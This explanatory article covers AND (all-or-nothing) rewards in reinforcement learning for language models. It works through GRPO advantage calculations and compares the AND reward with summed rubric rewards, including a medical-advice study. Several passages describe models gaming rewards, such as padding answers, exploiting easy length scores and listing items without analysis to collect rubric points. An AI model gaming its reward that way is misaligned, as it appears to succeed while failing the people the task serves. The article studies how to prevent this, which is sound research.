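# AND rewards in reinforcement learning: paying a model only when every criterion passes

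## What an AND reward is and how it enters training

An AND reward is a rule for scoring a language model's answers during training, in which an answer earns 1 if it meets every one of several criteria and 0 if it misses any. Some papers call this rule "all-pass" or "all-or-nothing." Designers choose it so that a high score on one criterion cannot make up for failure on another, as it can when the reward adds the scores together. Most of the experiments on AND rewards date from 2025 and 2026 and used small open models, so conclusions about larger systems are tentative.

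### How scores change a model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Together, these probabilities define a distribution over whole answers to a prompt, which is called the policy in reinforcement learning. In each round of training, the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a number, the reward. An optimiser then changes the model's weights to make better-scored answers more likely and worse-scored ones less likely. The updated policy writes the answers for the next round.

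Nobody shows the model a correct answer in this loop, and only answers that the policy writes get a score, which limits what the model can learn. Verma (2026) writes in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training runs on one or a few GPUs, that reinforcement learning only amplifies what a model already manages some of the time.

A verifier checks an answer against a criterion. For some tasks, the verifier can be a short program. When DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained the reasoning models of *DeepSeek-R1*, a program compared the final answer to each maths problem with the known result, and a compiler ran competition code against a set of test cases. No such program can decide whether a letter sounds apologetic, so the verifier for that kind of criterion is usually a judge, a second language model that reads the answer and returns a verdict or a score.

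Judges work from a rubric, the list of criteria for a prompt, often with weights. For the benchmark in *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had human experts write rubrics of up to 20 criteria for more than 1,600 prompts, then had a judge assess each criterion separately. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) used checklist-style rubrics as the training reward. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) also trained with rubrics, generating five to ten weighted criteria from scientific documents. Their judge could read the source passage, but the policy could not.

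### From a list of verdicts to one number

A rubric produces a list of verdicts on each answer, but the optimiser needs a single number, so someone has to choose how to combine the verdicts.

Suppose a prompt asks for a reply to a customer who wants her money back. The rubric has five criteria: the reply must stay under 150 words, quote the order number, apologise, give the refund date and promise no discount. The verdicts are c₁ to c₅, each 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The policy's reply leaves out the refund date but passes the other four criteria. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) defines three rewards that apply here.

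| Reward | Definition | Score of this reply |
|---|---|---|
| AND reward | the product c₁ × c₂ × … × c₅ | 1 × 1 × 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 |
| Fraction reward | the share of criteria passed | 4/5 = 0.8 |
| Weighted sum | w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w₅c₅ | 4 × 0.15 = 0.6 |

The last row uses weights invented for this example, 0.4 for the refund date and 0.15 for each of the other four criteria. A reply that meets every criterion except the date scores 0.6, while a reply that meets only the date criterion scores 0.4, even though the date is the one thing the customer wanted to know. A designer who dislikes that result can raise the weight on the date, but with any finite set of positive weights, passing one criterion still partly makes up for failing another. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the weighted sum as its formula for a rubric reward.

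All three rewards are highest only for replies that pass every criterion. They differ in how they score imperfect replies, and early in training nearly every reply is imperfect. With five criteria, the AND reward has two possible values, the fraction reward has six, and the weighted sum above has ten. Bhattarai and colleagues defend partial credit because its intermediate values rank bad, partial and nearly complete answers at a stage when few answers are complete. The AND reward is designed to score all incomplete answers the same.

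A verifier that returns a score, say 7 out of 10, needs a threshold before its result can enter the product. Hugging Face's *Rubrics*, a tutorial for the OpenEnv toolkit, shows that this takes little code. The toolkit's Gate component returns zero when a score falls below a chosen threshold, and its Sequential component runs checks in order and stops at the first zero. Putting one Gate per criterion inside a Sequential, with each threshold set to full marks, makes an AND reward. Stopping early saves calls to an expensive judge. But it leaves no record of the later criteria, so a designer who wants to know which criteria are failing has to run them all.

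The rule is much older than language models. Researchers who study human judgement distinguish conjunctive decision rules, under which an option must meet a minimum on every attribute, from compensatory rules, under which strength on one attribute can offset weakness on another. In quality engineering, Derringer and Suich (1980) converted each measured property of a product into a desirability between 0 and 1 and took the geometric mean, so a single property with desirability 0 makes the overall score 0. If the desirabilities can only be 0 or 1, their geometric mean is the AND reward. The closest parallel is in code training, where the criteria are tests and a program that fails any of them is wrong. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) uses a correctness reward for code of 1.0 if the program passes all test cases. But it adds this to other rewards, for things like parsing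 without errors and having a non-empty reasoning block, which together are worth up to 2.1 points, so a program that fails its tests can still earn most of the available reward.

Benchmarks apply the same rule. He et al. count a response as a success only if it meets every criterion in its rubric. GPT-5, the best model they tested in late 2025, averaged 77.9% across their three categories of prompt. A benchmark can be this strict because no model has to learn from its scores.

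### What happens inside a group of answers

Most of the training runs in this literature use Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. An older method, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second large network to estimate how good an answer ought to be. GRPO drops that network and compares several answers to the same prompt with one another. For a group of G answers with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of answer i is

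Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The update makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average (a positive advantage) and less likely if its reward is below it (a negative advantage). A larger advantage produces a larger change, up to a cap that keeps any single step small. Every token in an answer receives the same advantage, so the update does not separate good sentences from bad ones. Lambert (2025) stresses in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only an answer's standing relative to its peers counts. Whether a reward of 0 counts against an answer therefore depends on the other answers' rewards, as two groups of eight replies to the refund prompt show.

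In the first group, several replies pass four of the five criteria, but none passes all five. Under an AND reward all eight earn 0, so the mean is 0 and every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a small constant or impose a floor to avoid dividing by it.) In a no-signal group like this one, the reward contributes nothing to the update, though many GRPO runs include a separate penalty for drifting away from the starting model, which can still move the weights a little. Verma describes a run in which the task was beyond the model, every group was all zeros, and the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps.

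In the second group, one reply passes every criterion and seven fail. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The successful reply gets (1 − 0.125)/0.331, about +2.65, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.125)/0.331, about −0.38. The table compares the fraction reward with the AND reward for the same eight replies, using an assumed spread of failures.

| Criteria passed | Replies | Advantage under the AND reward | Advantage under the fraction reward |
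|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 1 | +2.65 | +1.63 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | −0.38 | +0.82 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | −0.38 | 0 |
| 2 of 5 | 2 | −0.38 | −0.82 |
| 1 of 5 | 1 | −0.38 | −1.63 |

In the first group, no reply passes every criterion, so the AND reward produces no gradient (the direction in which the optimiser moves the weights). In the second group, one reply passes, which gives the seven failures a negative advantage. Training then makes all seven less likely by the same amount, however close they came to passing. The two replies that missed only the refund date are treated the same as the one that missed four criteria, whereas the fraction reward would have made those two more likely. Once the policy has learned the task and all eight replies pass, every reward equals the group average, so the advantages and the gradient return to zero.

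Training pushes down everything in a near miss, including its apology and order number as well as the gap where the date should be. The successful reply also has an apology and an order number, and there the same features are pushed up seven times as strongly. Only the date separates the successful reply from the near misses. The update from any one group is crude, but over many groups the updates add up in the right direction, because the average AND reward over the policy's answers is the probability that an answer passes every criterion, so raising the average raises that probability.

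The exact figures depend on how GRPO is implemented. *OR Else* (2026) notes that its estimate varies with how the standard deviation is computed. The numbers above divide by eight when averaging the squared deviations; dividing by seven, the other common choice, gives +2.47 and −0.35. Bhattarai and colleagues compare each answer with the average of only the other answers, which would give about +3.02 and −0.43. In all three cases, the signs are the same and every failure gets the same value.

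The rarity of full passes affects the advantages more than any of these conventions. With two full passes in eight answers, each pass gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58; with four, they get +1 and −1; with seven, each pass gets only +0.38 and the lone failure gets −2.65. Lambert notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. Larger groups strengthen this effect. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question, and a lone success among 64 would get an advantage of about +7.9. An AND reward makes lone successes common on hard prompts, so much of the training can depend on a few answers and on whether the verifier was right to pass them.

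### Single-metric optimisation and reward hacking

Single-metric optimisation and reward hacking come up constantly in discussions of rewards with several parts, and they are easy to confuse. In single-metric optimisation, one component of the reward rises while the others stagnate or fall. Reward hacking is gaining reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Suppose a delivery firm pays its couriers a bonus for each parcel that arrives on time and an equal bonus for each parcel that arrives intact. One courier starts to drive much faster, so more of his parcels arrive on time but more also arrive broken. His total bonus rises as long as the first change outweighs the second. This is single-metric optimisation, and his punctuality has really improved. Another courier games the reward by scanning her parcels as delivered while they are still in the van, which raises her punctuality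 score without getting anyone a parcel sooner.

Both failures occur in language model training. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) warns of a "seesaw effect" when a reward adds up many different signals, in which the model exploits the ones that are easier to raise, such as scores based on length, at the expense of factual consistency. DeepSeek-AI used rule-based checks instead of learned reward models, which are neural networks that predict a quality score, in its training on reasoning tasks, partly because of the danger of reward hacking. Both failures can also occur in the same answer. Padding an answer with empty sentences to raise a length score is reward hacking, and it is also single-metric optimisation if the answer becomes less accurate.

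Under an AND reward, the firm would pay only for parcels that were both on time and intact. The courier who delivered a broken parcel on time would earn nothing for it, instead of the half paid under the old scheme. But the courier who scanned a parcel early in the van would still earn the full bonus if it arrived intact.

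## Why joint payment should discourage optimising one score

The fast courier could earn more under the old scheme because his punctuality bonus stayed the same however many parcels he broke. A weighted sum rewards a language model in a similar way. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a paper on training with rubrics, gives the expected reward as w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where pᵢ is the probability that the policy's answer passes criterion i and wᵢ is that criterion's weight. Increasing pᵢ therefore raises the expected reward in proportion to wᵢ, however hard the criterion is to satisfy. In the paper's medical example, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care gets the same reward as a reminder to stay hydrated. The decision takes clinical reasoning that the policy does not reliably have, while the reminder takes almost no effort, so the policy will tend to learn to include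 reminders first.

### What one criterion is worth

Under an AND reward, the expected reward is the probability that an answer passes every criterion. If the criteria pass or fail independently, that probability is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p_K. The gain from raising one pass probability is the derivative of this product, which equals the product of the other probabilities. Improving on one criterion therefore raises the expected reward substantially only if the answer is likely to pass the rest. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* derives the same result for a grouped AND, where the gain is the product of the other pass probabilities in the group, multiplied by the group's share of the total weight.

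Suppose a policy is scored on three criteria from the refund prompt. It stays under 150 words in 90% of its replies, quotes the order number in 90%, and gives the refund date in only 20%. The chance of a full pass is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162. Giving the date in 30% of replies would raise the expected fraction reward by 0.033, and so would meeting the word limit every time. Under the AND reward, the improvement on dates would add 0.081, while the improvement on length would add only 0.018.

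This comparison assumes that a percentage point is equally easy to gain anywhere on the scale, which is unrealistic. A model's parameters act on logits, unbounded scores that are converted into probabilities. The same small change in a logit moves a probability of 0.5 much more than a probability of 0.9. A single pass probability p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of logit, so multiplying the derivatives by p(1 − p) gives the gain per unit of logit.

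| Criterion | Pass probability | Gain per unit of probability, fraction reward | Gain per unit of probability, AND reward | Gain per unit of logit, fraction reward | Gain per unit of logit, AND reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 150 words | 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.18 | 0.030 | 0.016 |
| Order number | 0.9 | 0.333 | 0.18 | 0.030 | 0.016 |
| Refund date | 0.2 | 0.333 | 0.81 | 0.053 | 0.130 |

Even the fraction reward pushes about 1.8 times as hard on the date as on the word limit, because the word limit has little room left to improve. Under the AND reward, the ratio is 8. The last column's general formula is P(1 − pᵢ), where P is the probability of a full pass, so the push is always strongest on the criterion that the policy fails most often. Under the fraction reward, by contrast, the push is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/K, which peaks at a pass rate of 50%, and a criterion that the policy passes 2% of the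 time gets the same push as one it passes 98% of the time.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which rescales the push on every criterion by roughly the same factor, so the ratios of 1.8 and 8 stay about the same.

### When several criteria are hard

The AND reward loses its advantage if the policy is bad at more than one criterion. Suppose the pass probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, so the chance of a full pass is only 0.009. Per unit of logit, the AND reward still pushes the hard criteria nine times as much as the easy one, by 0.008 each compared with 0.0009. But the fraction reward pushes all three by 0.030, nearly four times the AND reward's push on the hard criteria. In groups of eight replies, about 93% would contain no full pass and would be no-signal groups under the AND reward, compared with about 24% at the earlier probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2.

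A designer can check whether the AND reward gives a stronger incentive than the fraction reward to improve a criterion on a given prompt. Before any rescaling by GRPO, it does if the other criteria all pass together more than 1/K of the time, where K is the total number of criteria. With three criteria, the other two have to pass about 58% of the time each. With ten, the other nine have to pass about 77% of the time each. The AND reward therefore suits a policy that already does well on most criteria but neglects one. A policy that is weak on all of them may learn faster from the fraction reward, unless the designer can strengthen the AND reward's weak signal.

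### What the argument assumes

In practice, whether a reply passes one criterion is often related to whether it passes others. A careless reply is likely to miss several at once, and a long, thorough one may meet every factual criterion but break the word limit. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule that does not assume independence. After a small, idealised training step, the average score on a criterion changes in proportion to the covariance between that score and the reward across the policy's answers to the same prompt. The covariance is positive if higher-reward answers also tend to score better on the criterion, and negative if they tend to score worse.

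For independent criteria, this covariance reproduces the per-logit columns of the table. When the criteria are dependent and the reward is a weighted sum, the covariance adds up the criterion's covariances with each term in the reward, multiplied by that term's weight. The total can be negative, and then training makes the criterion worse while the reward goes up. Lu and Jiang did not study AND rewards, but their rule covers any way of combining scores. An answer that passes everything also passes criterion i, so under an AND reward the covariance is P(1 − pᵢ) however the criteria are related, where P is now the actual rate of full passes. This is never negative, so to first order an AND reward does not make one of its criteria worse to improve another.

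Conflict between criteria still hurts learning, because it makes full passes rarer. Suppose that stating the refund date often takes an extra sentence, so that only 60% of the replies with a date stay under 150 words. The full-pass rate falls from 0.162 to 0.108, and the AND reward's push on the date falls from 0.130 to 0.086. The fraction reward's push also falls, from 0.053 to 0.033. If no reply could state the date within the limit, every reply would get a reward of 0 and the policy would learn nothing from the prompt. Under a sum, it could still learn to meet whichever of the two criteria was easier.

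The per-logit figures also assume that every logit is equally easy to move, which is doubtful. Writing shorter replies is much easier to learn than working out a refund date. In the first example, training on the date raises the fraction reward faster than training on the word limit only if the date's logit takes less than 1.8 times as much training to move. Under the AND reward, that threshold rises to 8 times. If the date is twenty times as hard to learn, training will improve the word count first under either reward.

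A sum also trains the hard criterion eventually. Once the policy passes both easy criteria 99% of the time, the fraction reward pushes the date 16 times as hard as the word limit. With enough training and a short list of criteria that do not conflict, a sum should teach the policy to meet all of them. It can fail if the supply of easy points never runs out, or if collecting them worsens performance on the hard criterion. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* presents its reasoning as a claim about the objective, not as a proof of where the optimiser ends up.

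### What happened in training on sums

Lu and Jiang also tested how evenly combined objectives improve. They compared nine established methods of combining objectives with one of their own. The established methods ranged from an equal-weight sum to methods that adjust the weights during training or combine gradients. The main task was MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, with three rewards that were each 0 or 1. Accuracy required the right final answer. Clarity required a boxed answer and visible steps, such as a numbered list. Conciseness required an answer shorter than the running average of all the answers so far. They counted interference when an objective fell from its peak by more than both the noise and 15% of its range while another objective improved.

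Ten methods were each tested on three models of 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, for a total of 30 runs with REINFORCE, a simpler relative of GRPO. Interference appeared in 19 of these runs, and accuracy was the objective that fell each time. With GRPO, interference appeared in 21 of 30 runs.

Accuracy might have fallen anyway because reinforcement learning is unstable, so Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base on each objective alone. Accuracy rose from 0.020 to 0.535 when trained alone, but only to 0.359 under the equal-weight sum, averaged over three seeds. Under the sum, the model lost some of the maths it had learned, and accuracy dropped by 0.141 from its peak, compared with 0.059 when accuracy was the only objective. Its answers also shrank from 989 tokens to 113, compared with 505 under accuracy-only training. The conciseness criterion probably explains much of this. Its target falls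 as the answers get shorter, so there is always pressure to shorten them further.

The same thing happened in code, where the share of programs passing their tests fell from 0.565 to 0.424 as the programs shrank from 73 tokens to 19. News summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4.

A designer could raise the weight on accuracy, which Lu and Jiang's method does automatically when accuracy's covariance drops below a target. At the method's most aggressive setting, accuracy had 74% of the total weight by the end and a final score of 0.435, higher than with the sum but still well short of 0.535.

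The results depend heavily on the model. Of the 19 REINFORCE runs with interference, 18 used one of the two Qwen2.5 models. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the plain sum caused interference. Model size did not determine the outcome, since under the same method accuracy fell from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B-Base but rose from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B-Base. On GSM8K, a set of easier maths problems, the plain sum raised accuracy from 0.08 to 0.85 even on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base. The covariance rule does not fully explain these results. On MATH-500, accuracy had a negative covariance with the sum on fewer than 1% of prompts, yet it still fell from its peak. A guarantee about single steps, including the one for AND rewards, is therefore weak evidence about a whole run.

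None of the ten methods was an AND reward. The closest was smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation, which concentrates on whichever objective is furthest behind. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, its final accuracy was 0.44, higher than the plain sum's but at least 0.10 below its own peak. On an instruction-following task, it collapsed to one-token replies. The Qwen base model would have had difficulty starting to learn from an AND reward. Only 2% of its answers were accurate, so at most 2% could pass all three criteria, and at least 85% of groups of eight would have contained no full pass.

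A much smaller run shows that a criterion can get worse when the reward leaves it out. An experimenter trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K problems and rewarded it only for putting its answer inside the requested tags. Format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000 in 100 steps, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first 20 steps. When the experimenter rewarded only accuracy, format compliance fell from 0.390 to 0.062.

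This run supports rewarding everything that matters, but not AND rewards in particular, because a weighted sum can do the same. The experimenter also tried a sum with 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format. Format rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. With one seed and 50 evaluation problems, the small gain in accuracy could be noise, though the collapse to 0.025 is less likely to be.

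### A parallel in the economics of pay

Economists have long studied a version of this problem, in which an employer pays a worker for several tasks and the worker neglects some of them. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model (*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, 1991), raising the pay for one task draws the worker's attention away from the others, so the best contract can be a fixed wage that doesn't depend on measured performance.

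*Adverse Specialization* (MacDonald and Marx, 2001) reaches a conclusion much closer to an AND reward. In its model, the tasks are substitutes for the worker, who would rather concentrate on one. The employer gets more from each task if the other also succeeds, so for the employer they are complements. The best contract makes the worker treat them as complements too, by paying large rewards only for success on several tasks.

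Ederer, Holden and Meyer describe the conditions behind this result in *Gaming and Strategic Ambiguity in Incentive Provision* (2009). Each of two tasks either succeeds or fails, and only the worker knows which one he finds easier. A contract needs at most four payments, one for each combination of outcomes. The more the employer needs both tasks done, the more of the pay should depend on both succeeding. The published version, *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (2018), proves that linear pay, the counterpart of a weighted sum, cannot get both kinds of worker to put effort into both tasks if workers know the rates in advance.

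An AND reward over two criteria is one of these four-payment contracts, with 1 for a double success and 0 for everything else. It is probably not the optimal one, because MacDonald and Marx find that the best contract is typically nonmonotone, meaning that an extra success can sometimes reduce the pay, and an AND reward never does that. Ederer and colleagues also repeat Holmstrom and Milgrom's 1987 warning that a scheme with only two wages works ideally if the employer's assumptions are exactly right, but can perform badly if they are slightly wrong. An AND reward also has only two payments, so a badly placed threshold or an unreliable judge could make it perform badly.

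Ederer and colleagues instead prefer to keep the pay linear and not tell the worker which task will earn more. A worker who dislikes risk then hedges by doing both. This is unlikely to work for language models, because standard training maximises average reward without penalising risk. Shuffling the reward weights at random would have roughly the same effect as training on their average.

In one respect, the comparison with workers also makes the AND reward look more effective than it is. A worker who has never finished both tasks can read in his contract what finishing both pays and change his plans, but a policy gets no benefit from the rule until it happens to write an answer that passes every criterion.

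## A worked case: medical advice scored by a sum and by grouped criteria

None of the training runs above compared a sum with an AND reward. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (September 2026), which trained small models to give medical advice, comes closest to a clean comparison. Some of its runs kept every criterion word for word and changed only how the verdicts were combined into a score.

### Two scores for one answer

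The researchers trained two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with GRPO for 300 steps. Each step used 64 prompts and eight answers per prompt, and they did every main run with three random seeds. The rubrics for the medical prompts usually had about 30 criteria. Doubao-mini judged the answers during training, and the baseline run's reward was a weighted sum of its verdicts.

The researchers evaluated the trained policies on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations, using a different judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. They gave each policy two scores out of 100. The first, rubric coverage, is the weighted share of a conversation's own detailed criteria that the answer meets. These criteria resemble the ones in the training rubrics, and coverage is the score papers usually report. The second, appropriateness, measures whether the answer gets the main decision right for this particular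 user, for example whether it states an emergency referral plainly or buries it in other text. It uses held-out criteria written by practising clinicians.

### From 32 criteria to four groups

One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. Its rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. Stating that the pain followed a car accident has a weight of 8, and describing whiplash or muscle strain as a common injury has a weight of 7. An answer therefore gets slightly more credit for repeating what the patient wrote than for offering a possible cause.

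The researchers' method, ProRubric, is a grouped AND. Before training, a language model sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation. For the car accident, the groups are recognising an emergency (weight 59), possible diagnoses (118), the examinations and scans to expect (36) and clear communication (20). A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights, and an answer earns that weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns.

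The language model also rewrites each group as a short paragraph with a failure clause, a condition that fails the group regardless of the rest of the answer. The emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent, and the diagnosis group fails if the answer offers only harmless explanations. The researchers added these clauses because an AND can only enforce what its criteria cover. The original rubrics did not penalise an answer for burying the key decision or recommending a risky test that the patient did not need.

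ProRubric changes both the wording and the grouping of the criteria, so the researchers also trained policies with the original criteria sorted into the same groups, with their wording unchanged. This "verbatim grouped AND" setup provides the best evidence on the effect of grouping alone.

Neither version is strictly an AND reward. The reward still sums points across groups, so an answer that fails the emergency group but passes the other three earns 174 of the 233 points, or about 75%. Within each group, the judge is told that every criterion must hold and returns one verdict, rather than a program multiplying separate verdicts. The judge may therefore overlook a small omission that would have made the product zero.

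### Editing answers before training

The researchers first checked what each reward would encourage. They took the untrained 4B model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in specific ways and recorded how each reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Paraphrasing an answer changed every reward by about one point, so differences of that size mean little.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Verbatim grouped AND | ProRubric |
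|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 | +3.3 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, mentioning one more item earns 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation loses only 0.9. A policy can therefore gain 6.4 points by dropping the advice and adding a name. The verbatim grouped AND removes the reward for naming things, and ProRubric's failure clauses add a large penalty for the needless test.

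Grouping did much less to raise the penalty for the missing advice. Deleting the advice lowers the score by 0.8 points under the verbatim grouped AND, which is no more than under the sum, and by only 2.2 under ProRubric. The untrained model's answers probably fail most groups already, and deleting advice can't lower the score of a group that has already failed.

Both rewards also favor longer answers. In a related test on 35 medical cases, the researchers added substantive material that made the answers considerably longer. This raised scores by 41.4 points under the sum and 48.8 under ProRubric. Policies trained with either reward learned to write long answers, as these results would predict.

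### What training did

The table gives the results for the 4B model, averaged over three seeds for the trained policies.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Mean length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Verbatim grouped AND | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by 5.5 points but lowered appropriateness by 28.1, to less than half its starting value. Looking only at coverage would have missed this decline. One user in the benchmark writes only "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and, according to the judge, met neither of the clinicians' two criteria for the case. One criterion is that an emergency referral should not be so wordy that it distracts the user from seeking care. The ProRubric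 policy met both criteria in 5,277 characters.

Verbatim grouping recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points, about a third of the loss. The worst grouped run scored 31.9 and the best run on the sum scored 28.4, so the effect is larger than the variation between seeds. ProRubric added only another 1.9 points, and its runs ranged from 34.5 to 39.8. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered appropriateness to 34.5, about the same as with verbatim grouping. The rewriting therefore did little for appropriateness without the clauses, although coverage stayed about a point higher.

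The results for the 8B model were similar. Appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5 under the sum, while the verbatim grouped AND reached about 41 and ProRubric 45.8.

In repeat runs of the 4B model, appropriateness under the sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. With ProRubric it was still 50.3 after 50 steps but had fallen to 35.3 by step 300, about where the sum had been at step 50. Grouping clearly slowed the decline, but the runs stopped at step 300, so it is unknown whether the score would eventually have levelled off.

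Every policy trained on a rubric reward finished training with a lower appropriateness score than the untrained model. The researchers describe this as a trade-off, since the untrained model gives cautious answers that miss most of the detailed requirements. That defence is reasonable, but it doesn't establish whether the trained answers are better overall. When judges compared pairs of answers without a rubric, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model to ProRubric in 80% of decided pairs, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 33%.

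Supervised fine-tuning avoided the drop. The researchers trained the same 4B model to imitate example answers released with the rubric dataset, each the best of six samples by rubric score. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and coverage was about level with ProRubric's. The training data is therefore unlikely to have caused the drop, and the study's best medical policy on these two scores came from a method that doesn't use AND. However, the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, while ProRubric lost 0.1.

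### Other explanations for the drop

Length alone cannot explain why grouping helped, although the trained policies wrote three to four times as much as the untrained model. The researchers halved the response limit for the sum, which cut the average answer by 42%, to 6,800 characters, but appropriateness barely changed, at 27.1. They also generated new answers from both policies under the same cap of 2,048 tokens, and the judge preferred ProRubric's answers to the sum's in 83% of the medical pairs where it picked a winner.

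It may still explain part of what remained, since even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. The reward-trained policies that stayed below 5,000 characters scored between 48.0 and 53.6, but all of them were also trained with a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The researchers next tested that penalty as a control. With a small penalty, the sum's appropriateness stayed between 25 and 28 while its coverage fell. A larger one, with a coefficient of 0.04, brought appropriateness back to 49.3 but left coverage at 28.4, less than two points above the untrained model. ProRubric with a coefficient of 0.01 scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, arguably the best compromise among the reward-trained policies. The researchers had predicted that ProRubric would lead the sum by at least 10 points of appropriateness at a coefficient of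 0.005 and by at least 5 at 0.04. The leads were 11.1 and 4.3, so the second prediction failed.

The researchers tried to fix the sum by changing its weights. They tripled the weight of criteria marked as critical, gave no weight to formatting and duplicate criteria, and gave negative weight to criteria that called for needless tests. Appropriateness was 25.3, no better than before. This rules out one plausible set of weights, though a much larger weight on the critical criteria might have worked better.

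Adding a criterion worked better. The new criterion required the policy to answer the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. It carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight, depending on the number of groups in the matching ProRubric rubric. With it, the plain sum reached 34.2, almost as high as verbatim grouping, and ProRubric reached 43.1, so some of the damage evidently came from what the rubrics left out. The researchers do not count the added criterion as part of their method because it covers nearly the same things as the held-out criteria. That overlap makes it a poor test of generalisation, but designers are still free to include what a good answer needs in their rubrics.

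The judge's influence on the results is harder to rule out. DeepSeek-V4-Pro both wrote ProRubric's groups and graded the results, so it might favour answers that fit its own wording. In a single run, using groups written by another model changed appropriateness by less than two points, and the verbatim version contains no rewritten text. GPT-5.6-luna also graded the same answers and gave the untrained model 33.7, the sum 14.4, the verbatim grouped AND 22.4 and ProRubric 20.3. Grouping still beats the sum under this judge, but ProRubric loses its advantage over the verbatim version.

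No clinician graded the trained policies' answers. On a separate set of answers labeled by physicians, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with the physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement). It did worse on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57), which is a concern because the trained policies write answers of 10,000 characters.

### Does it have to be a hard AND?

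The researchers tried several other ways to avoid adding up individual criteria, all on the 4B model. These did about as well as ProRubric.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| ProRubric, pass or fail per group | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Partial credit per group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One holistic score for the checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| One AND over everything | 36.9 | 33.5 |

For partial credit, the judge scored each rewritten group from 0 to 3 instead of pass or fail. For the holistic score, it read the whole original checklist and rated the answer from 1 to 10. The holistic version has no groups or rewritten text and doesn't require anything to pass, yet it matched ProRubric, and its three runs fell within 0.2 points of one another. On the 8B model it scored 47.6, slightly above ProRubric's 45.8. In the edit test it added only 1.4 points for naming an item and subtracted 4.5 for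 a needless test. *Rubrics as Rewards* had already found a holistic score stronger overall than a weighted sum when training a 7B model.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore does not claim that a hard AND is the better way to combine criteria. In all the successful variants, no criterion adds a fixed amount to the reward on its own. This is true of an AND, but also of scoring by a judge who weighs the whole answer.

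The single AND over all the criteria shows the drawbacks strictness can have. It matched ProRubric on appropriateness but had lower coverage, and 63% to 66% of its groups of eight answers were no-signal groups. That share is surprisingly low. If a policy met each of 30 criteria independently 70% of the time, it would meet all 30 about once in 44,000 answers, and almost every group would have no signal. The share was probably lower because the researchers merged the whole checklist into one rewritten description, which the judge seems to have treated as a question about overall quality. Multiplying 30 separate verdicts would be far stricter, and this experiment provides little evidence of how that would perform.

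Results from a larger model give some support to the case against sums. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), by a team at the Korean company NAVER, compares a weighted sum with a holistic score as rewards in the medical training of a 31-billion-parameter model. After 200 steps, the model trained on the sum scored 56.2 on HealthBench Hard, a subset of difficult conversations, and the model trained on the holistic score scored 50.5. But the first model's answers were about twice as long, and after an adjustment for length it scored 3.8 against 31.9. The team trained most configurations only once, so small differences should be read with caution, but the length-adjusted difference is very large. The team chose the holistic score and did not test an AND reward.

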